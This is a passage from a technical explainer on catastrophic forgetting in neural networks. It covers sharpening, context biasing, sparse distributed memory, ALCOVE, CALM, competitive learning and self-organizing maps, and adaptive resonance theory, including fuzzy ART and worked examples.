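where $n$ is the number of hidden units and the bracketed expression is the number of ways to choose $k$ of them. For eight hidden units and eleven inputs, this gives $k = 2$, the best value in the experiment. If the number of inputs is unknown, he suggested sharpening about $\log n$ units, based on earlier work on interference in distributed memories. He did not specify the base of the logarithm, and for $n = 8$ this matters. The natural logarithm gives about 2, and the logarithm to base 2 gives 3, which tripled the relearning time.

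### A larger problem

A test with twelve associations and eight hidden units is very small. The next test, in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (French, 1994), used the 1984 voting records of members of the US Congress. A network with 16 inputs, ten hidden units and one output learned the party of 50 members from their votes. French then invented ten "mavericks", who voted like one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. When he trained the network on the mavericks alone, it completely forgot the original 50 members.

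Sparse codes made this problem worse. When French sharpened only a few units, the network took significantly longer to relearn the fifty members than it did with standard backpropagation. Relearning time returned to the standard level when he sharpened four. His earlier rule would have chosen three, because ten units form only 45 pairs, too few for fifty members, but 120 triples. Having enough possible codes was evidently not sufficient to prevent the slowdown.

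French traced the failure to the codes. With two units sharpened, the codes for Democrats and Republicans overlapped little on average, but mostly because many units were inactive for both. The overlap that remained was concentrated in very few active units, so changing the weights of those units disturbed the answers for both parties, and few other active units were left to compensate.

French's 1991 measure of overlap can mislead because it averages over all the units in a layer. Suppose two inputs have identical codes in a layer of ten units, with two units at 0.9 and the rest at 0. The measured overlap is only 0.18, yet any correction to the answer for one input changes the answer for the other by the same amount. If each input instead has five units at 0.9, three of them shared, the measured overlap rises to 0.27, but only 60% of the correction carries over.

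French concluded that a network needs codes that are far apart but still use much of the hidden layer. His replacement method, *context biasing*, compares each new hidden code with the code for the previous example. If a unit is at least as active as it was for the previous example, its target becomes

$$A + d\beta\,(1-A)$$

and otherwise it becomes $(1-d\beta)A$. Here $d$ is the share of output targets that differ between the two examples, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.5. With one output for party, $d$ is 1 when the parties differ and 0 when they match.

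Suppose a network sees a Democrat and then a Republican, and two of its hidden units have activations of 0.6 and 0.3 for the Democrat and 0.7 and 0.2 for the Republican. With $\beta = 0.2$, the new targets for the Republican are 0.76 and 0.16, which makes the two codes more different. The training program then propagates the difference between the targets and the current activations back to the input weights, as in sharpening. The method cut relearning time by more than half compared with standard backpropagation, and its codes spread across all ten units. French had deliberately chosen data on which sparse codes failed, so the result shows that sparsity can fail but not how often.

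Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, identified another problem with sharpening. In many situations, a network that uses it has a fairly high chance of never finishing its initial learning, because items in the same training list can end up with overlapping codes.

Murre also found that enlarging a standard network's hidden layer from five units to 20 slightly worsened its recall of ten random patterns learned one at a time. Roughly half the hidden units in such a network respond to any pattern, so the expected number of active units that two patterns share rises from 1.25 in a layer of five to 5 in a layer of 20. Murre's analysis of Ratcliff's recognition experiments suggested that as few as two shared active units could almost erase the earlier pattern. Widening a layer therefore reduces overlap only if something also keeps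 the proportion of active units down.

### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Sharpening has to find separate codes while the network learns, whereas Kanerva's sparse distributed memory fixes them in advance. As French describes the design, each storage location has a fixed 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters. To store a 1,000-bit pattern, the memory selects every location whose address differs from the pattern in at most 450 bits. In each selected location, it adds 1 to the counter for every bit that is 1 and subtracts 1 for every bit that is 0.

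Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ in 500 places on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A limit of 450 differences is about three standard deviations below the average, so each pattern reaches only about 1,000 of the million locations. Similar patterns select many of the same locations, so a slightly corrupted version of a pattern can retrieve the original.

To read a pattern, the memory selects locations in the same way, adds up their counters for each bit and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive. The pattern itself contributes about 1,000 to each total in the correct direction. Every other stored pattern adds a little noise through any of the few locations it shares with this one. For random patterns, the combined noise has a standard deviation of roughly 140 after 10,000 patterns, too small to flip any bits. After 100,000 patterns it is about 450, enough to flip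 about 1% of them.

The memory keeps working until it nears 100,000 patterns because its update adds each new pattern to the counters without correcting an error. Storing one more item therefore cannot push an old answer all the way to a new target. *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) counts it among the models whose recall of old items declines gradually. Once the memory is saturated, however, it can't reliably store new items either. Researchers have since built a trainable version.

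### ALCOVE's narrow receptive fields

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, takes a different approach to limiting overlap: each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own position. ALCOVE is a model of how people learn categories. It represents each item as a point in a space whose dimensions might be size or brightness, and places one hidden unit at the position of every training example, or "exemplar". In its usual form, the activation of hidden unit $j$ is

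$$a_j = \exp\left(-c\sum_i \alpha_i\,|h_{ji} - x_i|\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the input's value on dimension $i$, $h_{ji}$ is the unit's position on that dimension, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the model gives to the dimension. The constant $c$, the *specificity*, sets how quickly the response fades with distance. The output units add up weighted hidden activations. Gradient descent trains those weights and the attention strengths, but the positions of the hidden units stay fixed.

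The specificity controls the trade-off between retention and generalisation. In the example below, two exemplars, A and B, are one unit apart on a single dimension with an attention strength of 1, and each has its own hidden unit. The middle column shows how far A's output moves when the network learns a new answer to B. The right-hand column shows the output for a new item halfway between A and B when the network has instead learned to output 1 for both.

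| Specificity $c$ | Movement of A, as a share of B's correction | Output for an item halfway between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.16 |

A weak output may still be enough for a correct choice if the outputs for the other categories are weaker. But a network with very narrow fields has little basis for classifying anything far from its exemplars. Kruschke fits $c$ to human data as a free parameter.

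Kruschke (1993), in *Human Category Learning*, compared ALCOVE with a standard backpropagation network on data from human learners. After both networks were trained on new exemplars, the standard network catastrophically forgot earlier associations, but ALCOVE did not. The comparison is better evidence than a demonstration on artificial patterns because it also tested how well each model fitted what people did.

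ALCOVE needs extra memory for its stability. It has one hidden unit per exemplar, so it keeps the position of every training input, which is close to storing the data. Kruschke also describes a version that scatters hidden units over the whole space, but the number of units needed to cover a space evenly grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

The attention strengths can also cause interference, even though the hidden units' positions are fixed. They apply to every hidden unit, so if learning a new task reduces attention to size, two old items that differ only in size begin to produce the same code.

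### CALM's search for unused units

The Categorizing And Learning Module (CALM), which Murre developed with R. H. Phaf and G. Wolters, makes hidden units compete. Each module contains representation units that respond to the input, inhibitory units through which they suppress one another, and an arousal unit that responds to the amount of competition. When an input is familiar, a unit already strongly connected to it wins quickly. When an input is new, no unit clearly wins, so competition and arousal rise. High arousal triggers a search, mostly among units that do not yet represent anything, and speeds up learning.

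The design directs new inputs to unused units and reserves fast learning for them. It limits overlap within a module by having a single unit win. Adaptive resonance theory uses a similar search, but also explicitly tests whether the winner matches the input. Any such search needs unused units. When a module runs out, a new input must either go unlearned or share a unit with an old input.

Murre recommended CALM as a combination of several partial remedies, but his 1992 experiments used backpropagation networks and did not measure CALM's forgetting. He also argued that all the successful remedies he reviewed, including rehearsal, worked mainly by making the hidden codes for successive lists more distinct. This is too strong as a general account, because the least-squares method of Liu and colleagues removed forgetting without changing the codes, and rehearsal directly corrects errors on old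 items, whatever it does to their codes.

### The cost to generalisation and discrimination

French expected from the start that sharpening would reduce a network's ability to generalise, because it forces the input through a bottleneck and loses information. But Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that sparse codes left the overall level of output activity largely unchanged, and concluded that generalisation would not decline. French replied in 1994 that the pattern of outputs could change radically even if the overall level stayed the same.

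In his first example, a network with two hidden units must sort three inputs into three categories. This is easy when activations can vary freely between 0 and 1, but perfect one-unit sharpening would leave only two codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), too few for three categories. In his second example, a network with ten hidden units and one active unit per input would struggle to learn fifteen categories for the same reason.

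The second example has eight inputs, three hidden units and five outputs. The network learns three patterns:

| Input | Sharpened hidden code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 11110000 | 100 | 10000 |
| 00111100 | 010 | 00100 |
| 00001111 | 001 | 00001 |

The second and fourth output units now stay off whatever the input. Three hidden units can never produce more than three independent dimensions of output, so French overstated the difference when he argued that a standard network would give a richer response to new inputs, in five dimensions rather than three. What a fully sharpened network really loses is a standard network's ability to give intermediate answers to intermediate inputs, because it has only three codes and so only three possible answers.

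A distinction that Lewandowsky drew at a workshop in 1993 resolves part of the dispute. According to French's summary in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, Lewandowsky found that methods such as sharpening could reduce interference without harming generalisation if they left the response functions of the hidden units unchanged, but that methods that separate the receptive fields of fixed hidden units did impair generalisation. The calculation for ALCOVE agrees with the second finding. French's examples describe sharpening carried to its limit, and a partly sharpened network may lose much less.

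In 1995, Noel and Amanda Sharkey identified a different kind of failure, which they called *catastrophic remembering*. It affects networks trained to reproduce their inputs, which researchers used as models of recognition memory. If the output closely matches the input, the experimenter counts the item as familiar. A network that has learned enough items may learn to copy any input, including items it has never seen.

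A network can forget nothing and generalise perfectly, yet be unable to tell old items from new ones. For example, a simple linear network with no constant terms, trained to reproduce (1, 0) and (0, 1), must learn to copy each input number to the matching output. It then also reproduces (1, 1) perfectly and so "recognises" an item that was never in training. With eight inputs, training on eight suitably varied patterns has the same effect.

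### Pretraining without imposed sparsity

Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported in 1993 that networks could avoid interference without any rule that forced their hidden codes apart. They first trained a network on a large sample of the same kind of material as the later items, then had it learn new items in sequence. French reports in the workshop summary that this virtually eliminated interference, measured by the time needed to relearn the original items. The pretrained network gave new items more distinct hidden codes than an untrained network did.

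Pretraining could reduce interference by making representations overlap less, by making errors on new examples smaller, or both. A network that has already learned the regularities of a domain will often be nearly right about a new example, so it has little to correct. French's summary does not separate the two effects.

Both explanations hold only if new items follow the old regularities. French's mavericks broke those regularities because they shared key votes with known members but required the opposite answer. Prior knowledge of how the parties vote would have increased the initial error on them, so pretraining protects least when new material contradicts the old.

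Murre's simulations also suggest that the structure of the training material matters. Hetherington and Seidenberg had largely prevented forgetting of addition facts by phasing old problems out gradually. Murre tried a similar moving window on ten random patterns, but even with four patterns in the window, recall was hardly better than after training in two separate blocks. Rehearsing a few patterns drawn at random from everything learned so far worked much better. The two studies differed in other ways too, but addition facts, unlike random patterns, share a rule, so training on some can help the network retain those no longer in training.

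French later obtained semi-distributed codes without a sharpening rule. His 1997 model has two interacting networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage. To protect old knowledge, it feeds random inputs through the storage network and mixes the resulting input–output pairs, called *pseudopatterns*, into training on new items. French found that this process produced compact codes. Because pseudopatterns are a form of rehearsal, the model's gradual forgetting cannot be credited to the codes alone.

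## How does competitive learning work, and why can it still forget?

French needed an extra training step to make a backpropagation network's codes sparser. Competitive learning starts with a local code, and only the unit that responds to an input learns from it, so inputs that activate different units do not interfere with each other. However, the learning rule can still move a unit away from its old inputs and toward new ones.

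### From Rosenblatt to Rumelhart and Zipser

Competitive learning is *unsupervised*, meaning that the network sorts inputs into groups without being told which groups are right. Frank Rosenblatt attempted this around 1960 with the perceptron, the forerunner of the MLP. David Rumelhart and David Zipser describe the attempt in their chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). Rosenblatt's rule strengthened the weights from the active inputs whenever the perceptron output 1 and weakened them whenever it output 0. The larger group received more reinforcement, so its weights grew without limit, and eventually the perceptron put every input in that group. Rosenblatt solved the problem by limiting the growth of the weights, for example by shrinking all of them by a fixed fraction before each update.

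Christoph von der Malsburg used a similar limit in his 1973 model of cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. Each unit had a fixed total amount of weight, so it could strengthen some connections only by weakening others. Grossberg analysed a closely related network in 1976. Carpenter (1992), in *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory*, traces the design back to Karl Steinbuch's earlier "learning matrix", in which an outside teacher chose the active category during training. In competitive networks, the units' own responses to the input determine the active category. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map followed in 1982, and Rumelhart and Zipser published a study of a simplified version of competitive learning in 1985.

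### The learning rule

Each competitive unit has one weight for every input line, so its weights mark a point in the same space as the inputs. Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, gives the conventional algorithm, which repeats two steps for every input $x$:

1. Find the unit whose weight vector $w_i$ is nearest to $x$. Set its activity $y_i$ to 1 and the activity of every other unit to 0.
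2. Change the weights of each unit by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, y_i\,(x - w_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first step is *winner-take-all* (WTA) competition. In the second, the winner moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the input, and the losers stay where they are. With a learning rate of 0.1, a winner at 0.6 moves to 0.62 for an input of 0.8.

Rumelhart and Zipser used von der Malsburg's version, in which the winning unit takes a fraction of every weight and shares the total equally among its active input lines. Suppose a unit has four weights of 0.25, the fraction is 0.2 and the first two lines are active. Each weight loses 0.05, and the two active lines split the total of 0.2, so the weights become (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). They have moved a fifth of the way toward (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is the input scaled so that its values add up to 1.

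Over many inputs, each unit settles near the centre of the group of inputs that it wins. For instance, a competitive network can choose 256 colours to display a photograph that contains millions. Each unit represents one colour in the palette, and each pixel shifts the nearest palette colour slightly toward its own.

Rumelhart and Zipser showed that the rule can find structure that nobody built into the network. In one experiment, each input switched on two neighbouring points of a 4 × 4 grid, which has 24 such pairs. The network had two competing units and no information about which points were neighbours. After 400 presentations, each unit responded to pairs in one half of the grid. The dividing line was usually horizontal or vertical, and its position depended on the starting weights and the order of the inputs.

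In another experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser used images of the letters A, B, S and E as input to two units. One unit learned to respond to A and E and the other to B and S, because the letters in each group had similar shapes in the font used. They then put a second letter beside each one, to make the pairs AA, BA, SB and EB. Now one unit responded to AA and BA and the other to SB and EB. Adding the second letters had changed the statistics of the input, and the units now grouped the first letters differently. The statistics of the input also change when a network trains on one task and then another.

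### Updates without backpropagated errors

Each weight change in competitive learning depends on three quantities available at the connection: the input value, the activity of the receiving unit, and the current weight. Backpropagation, by contrast, has to reuse the output weights to carry errors backward, which Carpenter calls *weight transport*.

Competitive learning can do without weight transport because of the error that it reduces. For each input, that error is half the squared distance to the winner:

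$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x - w_{\text{winner}}\rVert^2$$

The losers' weights do not affect this error, and moving the winner's weights downhill on it gives exactly the rule above. The network still has to compare all its units to find the winner. A simple circuit can do this if each unit excites itself and inhibits the others.

Local updates do not by themselves prevent forgetting. Like backpropagation, the rule reduces the error on the current input without accounting for earlier ones. Old categories are protected only when their units lose, because losing units are not updated.

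### Self-organizing maps

In a self-organizing map, the units occupy fixed places in a row or a grid. The nearest unit still wins, but its neighbours in the grid learn too:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, h(d_i)\,(x - w_i), \qquad h(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the grid distance between unit $i$ and the winner, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. This bell-shaped function is a common choice for $h$. With $\sigma = 1$, the winner moves by the full learning rate, a unit next to it by 61% of that rate, and a unit two places away by 14%. Nearby units therefore learn to respond to similar inputs, and the grid becomes a rough map of the data. In the palette example, similar colours would end up next to each other.

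The neighbour updates weaken the protection that losing units otherwise have. A new input changes both the winner and nearby units, which may represent old categories. Training programs usually shrink the neighbourhood over time, which reduces this effect.

### Dead units

A unit that starts far from all the inputs may never win, so it never learns and stays far away. Researchers call it a *dead unit*. Rumelhart and Zipser had to deal with this problem in their letter experiments, because many points of their 7 × 14 grid never became active. A unit with most of its weight on those points could lose to a unit whose weight lay on points that all the letters shared.

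They tried two remedies, which gave similar results. In "leaky learning", the losers also move toward each input, at about a tenth of the winner's rate. In the other, a unit becomes more sensitive each time it loses and less sensitive each time it wins, until every unit wins some inputs. Mozer instead added a term that pushes the units to win equally often, and gradually reduced its strength to zero so that it would not distort the final solution. A self-organizing map partly avoids the problem because a unit that never wins still moves when a neighbour wins.

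These remedies suit training in which all kinds of input keep recurring. In sequential training they can cause forgetting, because a unit that stores an old category also stops winning when its inputs stop arriving. Leaky learning gradually moves such a unit toward the new material. Rising sensitivity eventually makes it win a new input, and it then learns at the full rate. The algorithm cannot distinguish a unit that has never learned anything from one that has learned a category whose inputs are currently absent.

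### How a category disappears

Even without neighbour updates or remedies for dead units, new inputs can erase an old category. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and a network has two units, unit 1 at 0.1 and unit 2 at 0.4, each representing a category it has already learned. The learning rate is 0.5, and the new inputs are all 0.9.

Unit 2 is nearer to 0.9, so it wins and moves halfway there, to 0.65. The next input moves it to 0.775. An input at 0.4 is now 0.375 away from unit 2 but only 0.3 from unit 1, so unit 1 wins it.

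| New inputs at 0.9 | Position of unit 1 | Position of unit 2 | Boundary between the units | Winner for an input at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Unit 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.375 | Unit 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.4375 | Unit 1 |
| Many | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Unit 1 |

The network can no longer distinguish 0.1 from 0.4, although unit 1 has not moved. If inputs at 0.4 return, they pull unit 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.325 instead of restoring the old category, so unit 1 no longer represents 0.1 accurately either.

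In a self-organizing map, the same two inputs cause more forgetting. If the units are neighbours and $\sigma$ is 1, unit 1 also moves, from 0.1 to about 0.34 and then to 0.51. No unit is then near either of the old categories.

Forgetting can begin even earlier if the network also has to give answers. One common design, which Carpenter describes, adds an output layer and moves the winner's outgoing weights toward the target. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for an input at 0.4 and 1 for an input at 0.9. With the same learning rate, the first new input, at 0.9, changes the output of unit 2 from 0 to 0.5. Unit 2 still wins inputs at 0.4, so the network's answer to them also changes from 0 to 0.5, even though the correct answer is still 0.

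Competition limits the damage to some extent. With a hundred units spread over the input range, a block of inputs at 0.9 would change only the unit nearest to 0.9. Most old categories would be unaffected, whereas in an MLP the same block could change weights that every input uses. The risk of forgetting is greatest when the network has few units or when new inputs are far from every unit.

A lower learning rate only delays the loss. After a unit has won $n$ new inputs, its old position has a weight of $(1-\eta)^n$ in its current one. In the example, this weight is 25% after two inputs. An input at 0.4 is won by a different unit once unit 2 passes 0.7, which takes two inputs at a learning rate of 0.5, 18 at 0.05 and 92 at 0.01. Even small changes add up over a long block of new inputs because they all go in the same direction.

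Carpenter distinguishes two causes of this instability. One is that the best match may still be a poor one. Unit 2 won the first input at 0.9 from a distance of 0.5 because unit 1 was further away. The other is gradual drift, which can occur even when every input matches the winner well. Suppose each new input lies 0.1 above the current position of unit 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the unit moves by 0.05 each time and reaches 0.75 after seven inputs, far enough to lose the category at 0.4. Rejecting poor matches alone would therefore not be enough to protect old categories.

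### When is the coding stable?

Grossberg proved in 1976 that a competitive network can reach a perfectly stable classification if the input patterns are sparse enough, or if there are enough units for them. "Sparse" here means that the patterns are thinly scattered over the input space, not that few units are active in a code. If neither condition holds, the classification can be unstable.

The simplest stable case has one unit for each distinct pattern. Suppose the patterns are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and each has a unit whose weight equals it. Every input is then at zero distance from its winning unit, so the weights never change, whatever the order of presentation.

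With only two units, at 0 and 1, the same four patterns can keep changing category indefinitely. Suppose each pattern stays on until the winning unit reaches it. If 0.4 comes first, the unit at 0 wins and moves to 0.4. That unit is now also nearer to 0.6, so it wins both patterns. Blocks of 0 and 1 then return the units to their starting positions. If 0.6 now comes before 0.4, the other unit wins both patterns. Another round of 0 and 1 resets the units, and the cycle can repeat.

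This result led to a dispute. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, objected that his 1976 work had already shown that all of Rumelhart and Zipser's models learn in a "temporally unstable" way. He argued that a competitive network needs additional mechanisms to remain stable when its inputs are unrestricted.

Before this critique appeared, Rumelhart and Zipser had, in a footnote to their 1986 chapter, credited Grossberg with both the proof of stability and the warning about instability. They added that they had mostly studied cases with no perfectly stable classification, in which the patterns far outnumbered the units.

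The two sides therefore agreed on the mathematics but had different goals. Rumelhart and Zipser wanted to know what features a network would discover when its inputs were drawn at random from a fixed set. For that, the network only needs to spend most of its time in a sensible arrangement. They measured stability by how much the winning unit's input exceeded the other units' inputs on average, since small random movements are unlikely to change the winner when the margin is large. They also recognised that "an unfortunate sequence of stimuli" could push the network out of a stable state.

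Training on one task after another produces such a sequence by design, so Grossberg's objection matters more for catastrophic interference than it did for their experiments. His stability condition is also hard to satisfy here, because a designer who does not know what the network will have to learn later cannot know how many units will be enough.

Forgetting also occurs in simulations of self-organizing maps. Mermillod and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Fiona Richardson and Michael Thomas as evidence that catastrophic forgetting affects these maps as well as backpropagation networks. Richardson and Thomas studied forgetting together with critical periods, the stages of development after which some kinds of learning become much harder. The two are closely related in these maps because the usual way to prevent forgetting is to make the map less able to learn.

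### Stability by ending plasticity

Designers usually reduce the learning rate as training goes on. One schedule sets it to $1/n$ when a unit wins its $n$th input. The unit's position is then the average of all the inputs it has won, so early inputs count as much as recent ones.

Suppose unit 2 in the earlier example has already won 100 inputs at 0.4. With this schedule, it takes more than 150 inputs at 0.9 to pull the unit past 0.7, where it loses the old category. After 1,000 inputs at 0.4, it takes more than 1,500. The old category lasts longer in proportion to earlier training, but learning anything different takes proportionally more inputs too. Until then, unit 2 wins inputs at both 0.4 and 0.9, so the network treats old and new as the same category.

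A faster decline in the learning rate can protect the old category permanently. If the rate starts at 0.05 and falls by 10% after each new input, unit 2 never gets beyond about 0.60, however many inputs at 0.9 arrive. It keeps winning inputs at 0.4 but never represents 0.9 accurately, so the network would score well on a retention test only because it had stopped learning.

Carpenter notes that slowing or stopping learning after an initial period prevents the network from encoding an unexpected pattern that arrives later. It may also fail to protect the old categories, since they can become unstable during the initial period. A designer must also decide when to end that period, which is difficult if new tasks arrive without warning.

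A single learning-rate schedule for the whole network applies the same rate to familiar and new inputs, although a familiar input should change the weights little and a new one may need fast learning in an unused unit. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, argue that without a separate system for detecting novelty, a category learner must be either too rigid to form new categories or liable to recode familiar patterns endlessly. The matching test is the core of ART's system for detecting novelty.

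## How does ART stop new inputs from overwriting old categories?

Each category in ART has a *template*, a stored pattern of the features that its members share. When a category wins the competition for an input, a matching test compares the input with that category's template. If the match is poor, the network leaves the template unchanged and tries another category or creates a new one.

### The ART cycle

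For each input, the network goes through up to five steps:

1. **Choice.** Every category receives a score for its similarity to the input, and the category with the highest score wins.
2. **Match.** The network compares the winner's template with the input and works out how much of the input the template accounts for.
3. **Resonance.** If this share is at least as high as the vigilance, a threshold between 0 and 1, the winner learns.
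4. **Reset.** If the share is too low, the network switches the winner off for as long as the input lasts. The category with the next-highest score then takes the match test.
5. **New category.** If no existing category passes, an unused unit takes the input as its template.

In plain competitive learning, the winner learns straight after the first step.

"Resonance" refers to a loop of signals in which the input activates a category and the category sends its template back to the input layer. If the template and the input agree, the input and the category keep each other active long enough for learning to occur. Carpenter and Grossberg assign the match test to a separate "orienting subsystem", which sends a reset signal when too little of the input agrees with the template. Choice, matching and reset happen much faster than the weights can change, so reset shuts off a poorly matching category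 before it can learn anything.

As the categories settle, familiar inputs reach their categories directly, without a search. New inputs continue to trigger searches until the unused units run out. After that, an ART network cannot learn an input that matches no category, but its old templates stay unchanged, unlike the weights of an MLP, which can lose old learning when they change to fit new inputs.

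### ART 1 and ART 2

ART 1, which Carpenter and Grossberg described in full in 1987, accepts only binary inputs. When a category learns, its template keeps only the features that are also present in the input, so a template of 11110 and an input of 11100 give a new template of 11100. The match is the share of the input's active features that the template contains.

Because the match is a proportion, a mismatch in one feature matters more in a small pattern than in a large one. Carpenter and Grossberg give the example of two patterns that agree on two of three features, and two larger patterns that agree on 30 of 31. The matches are 67% and 97%, so a network with a vigilance of 0.9 separates the first pair but can group the second.

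In *A Modified ART 1 Algorithm more suitable for VLSI Implementations*, Serrano-Gotarredona and Linares-Barranco say that ART 1 learns stably, meaning that for any list of binary inputs, the weights reach their final values after a finite number of trials. But a category can later reject the input that created it. Suppose the vigilance is 0.8 and the input 11110 creates a category, which then learns 11100. If 11110 returns, the template contains only three of its four features. This 75% match is below the vigilance, so the input has to create a second category.

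ART 2 extended the method to graded inputs, such as pixel brightness, but it needed several stages of processing to normalise them. *ART 2-A* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) introduced a simplified version that ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. According to *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019), fuzzy ART has since largely replaced both and is arguably the most widely used ART model.

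### Fuzzy ART

*Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) adapted ART 1 to graded inputs. Instead of finding the features present in both the input and a category's stored pattern, it takes the smaller of the two values for each feature. Fuzzy set theory, in which items can partly belong to a set, uses the minimum in the same way. For binary inputs, the two rules give the same result.

The network first applies *complement coding*. An input $a$ consists of $M$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the network adds the complement of each:

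$$I = (a_1, \dots, a_M,\; 1-a_1, \dots, 1-a_M)$$

For example, (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5). The first half records how far each feature is present and the second half how far it is absent. The entries always sum to $M$, which prevents one form of category proliferation (creating far more categories than the task needs). A designer has to know the range of each feature in advance to scale it between 0 and 1, which may be difficult if later tasks are unknown.

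Each category $j$ has a template $w_j$ of $2M$ weights, all of which start at 1. In the formulas below, $I \wedge w_j$ is the list of the smaller values at each position, and vertical bars mean the sum of a list. The choice score is

$$T_j = \frac{|I \wedge w_j|}{\alpha + |w_j|}$$

where $\alpha$, the choice parameter, is a small positive number such as 0.001. The winner, $J$, passes the match test if

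$$\frac{|I \wedge w_J|}{|I|} \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the vigilance. It then learns by

$$w_J^{\text{new}} = \beta\,(I \wedge w_J^{\text{old}}) + (1-\beta)\,w_J^{\text{old}}$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives *fast learning*, in which each weight immediately becomes the smaller of its old value and the input's value. An unused unit, whose weights are all 1, simply copies the input.

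Carpenter and colleagues point out that backpropagation would forget if it learned this fast, because it would have to remove the whole error on each input as it arrived, like the two-weight toy network did with B. Fuzzy ART has no output error to remove, and the match test limits how much a template can change.

### Categories as boxes

With two input features, a category's four weights describe a rectangle. The first two weights are the coordinates of its lower-left corner, and the last two are 1 minus the coordinates of its upper-right corner. A new category's rectangle is a single point. Fast learning stretches the rectangle just enough to include each new member, so it is always the smallest rectangle that contains every input the category has learned. With more features, the rectangle becomes a higher-dimensional box.

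If the size of a box $|R_j|$ is the sum of its side lengths, then for any category that has learned something,

$$|R_j| = M - |w_j|$$

so the box grows as the weights shrink. The sum $|I \wedge w_J|$ in the match test is the total weight the category would have after fast learning on the input. Passing the test therefore means that the stretched box would be no larger than

$$M(1-\rho)$$

Vigilance sets the maximum size of a category. With two features and a vigilance of 0.69, the limit is 2 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.62.

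The choice score also has a geometric meaning. If $d$ is the distance from the input to the box, measured along the axes, and $\alpha$ is very small, then

$$T_j \approx 1 - \frac{d}{M - |R_j|}$$

A category therefore scores almost exactly 1 for an input inside its box. For an input outside, a large box must be closer than a small one to get the same score. Georgiopoulos, Dagher and colleagues (1999) explain in *Properties of learning of a Fuzzy ART Variant* that if an input lies inside two boxes, the network chooses the smaller one. The parameter $\alpha$ breaks the tie because it lowers the score slightly more for a category with a small total weight, which has a large box.

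### A worked example

Suppose a network with fast learning, a vigilance of 0.69 and $\alpha = 0.001$ receives five inputs in turn, and then the third one again.

| Input | Choice scores | Match test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4) | – | – | Founds category 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | Category 1: 0.70 | 0.70, passes | Box 1 grows to size 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | Category 1: 0.999 | 0.70, passes | Joins category 1, no weight changes |
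| (0.3, 0.3) | Category 1: 0.93 | 0.65, fails | Founds category 2 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | Category 1: 0.93; category 2: 0.80 | Category 1: 0.65, fails; category 2: 0.80, passes | Box 2 grows to size 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.5) again | Category 1: 0.9993; category 2: 0.9994 | Category 2: 0.80, passes | Joins category 2, no weight changes |

The first input gives category 1 the weights (0, 0.4, 1, 0.6). The second, in complement code, is (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4). Taking the smaller value at each position gives (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which adds up to 1.4. Dividing by the input's total of 2 gives a match of 0.70, just enough to pass. The four smaller values become category 1's new weights, and box 1 now runs from 0 to 0.4 on the first feature and from 0.4 to 0.6 on the second.

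The third input lies inside this box, so the box does not change. The fourth, (0.3, 0.3), lies just below it. Stretching the box to include this input would increase its size to 0.7, above the limit of 0.62, so ART creates category 2 for the input instead.

The fifth input, (0.3, 0.7), is only 0.1 above box 1 and 0.4 from category 2. Category 1 wins the competition but fails the match test, because its box would again grow to 0.7. The network switches off category 1 and tries category 2, which passes. Box 2 becomes a vertical line from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) that crosses box 1.

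When (0.3, 0.5) returns, it lies inside both boxes. Box 2 is smaller, so category 2 wins, even though category 1 has the same weights as when it first accepted this input and would still pass the match test. If someone had named categories 1 and 2 "cup" and "bowl", the network would now label this input "bowl" instead of "cup".

### What the stability guarantee covers

The learning rule can lower a weight or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. No weight can fall below zero, so every weight must eventually settle. Geometrically, boxes can only grow, and vigilance limits how far. Carpenter and colleagues state this as a theorem for inputs in any order, provided the network uses complement coding and fast learning. They also proved that when $\alpha$ is close to zero, after one pass through a finite list of inputs, presenting the same inputs again causes no further searches or weight changes.

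With fast learning, every input a category has learned also stays inside its box, so the category can't move away from its old members as it can in plain competitive learning.

The earlier example had a single input feature and categories at 0.1 and 0.4. With a vigilance of 0.75, no box can be larger than 0.25. An input at 0.9 is too far from both categories, so it starts a third. If inputs arrive at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the second category stretches to cover 0.4 to 0.6 but cannot stretch to include 0.7. It still includes 0.4, whereas a competitive unit following the same inputs would have moved away from 0.4.

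This protection depends on the one-way learning rule. Carpenter and colleagues cite an algorithm that B. Moore analysed in 1989. It accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of a category's centre, but it then moves the centre toward each accepted input, so its categories can change in an endless cycle.

### What it does not cover

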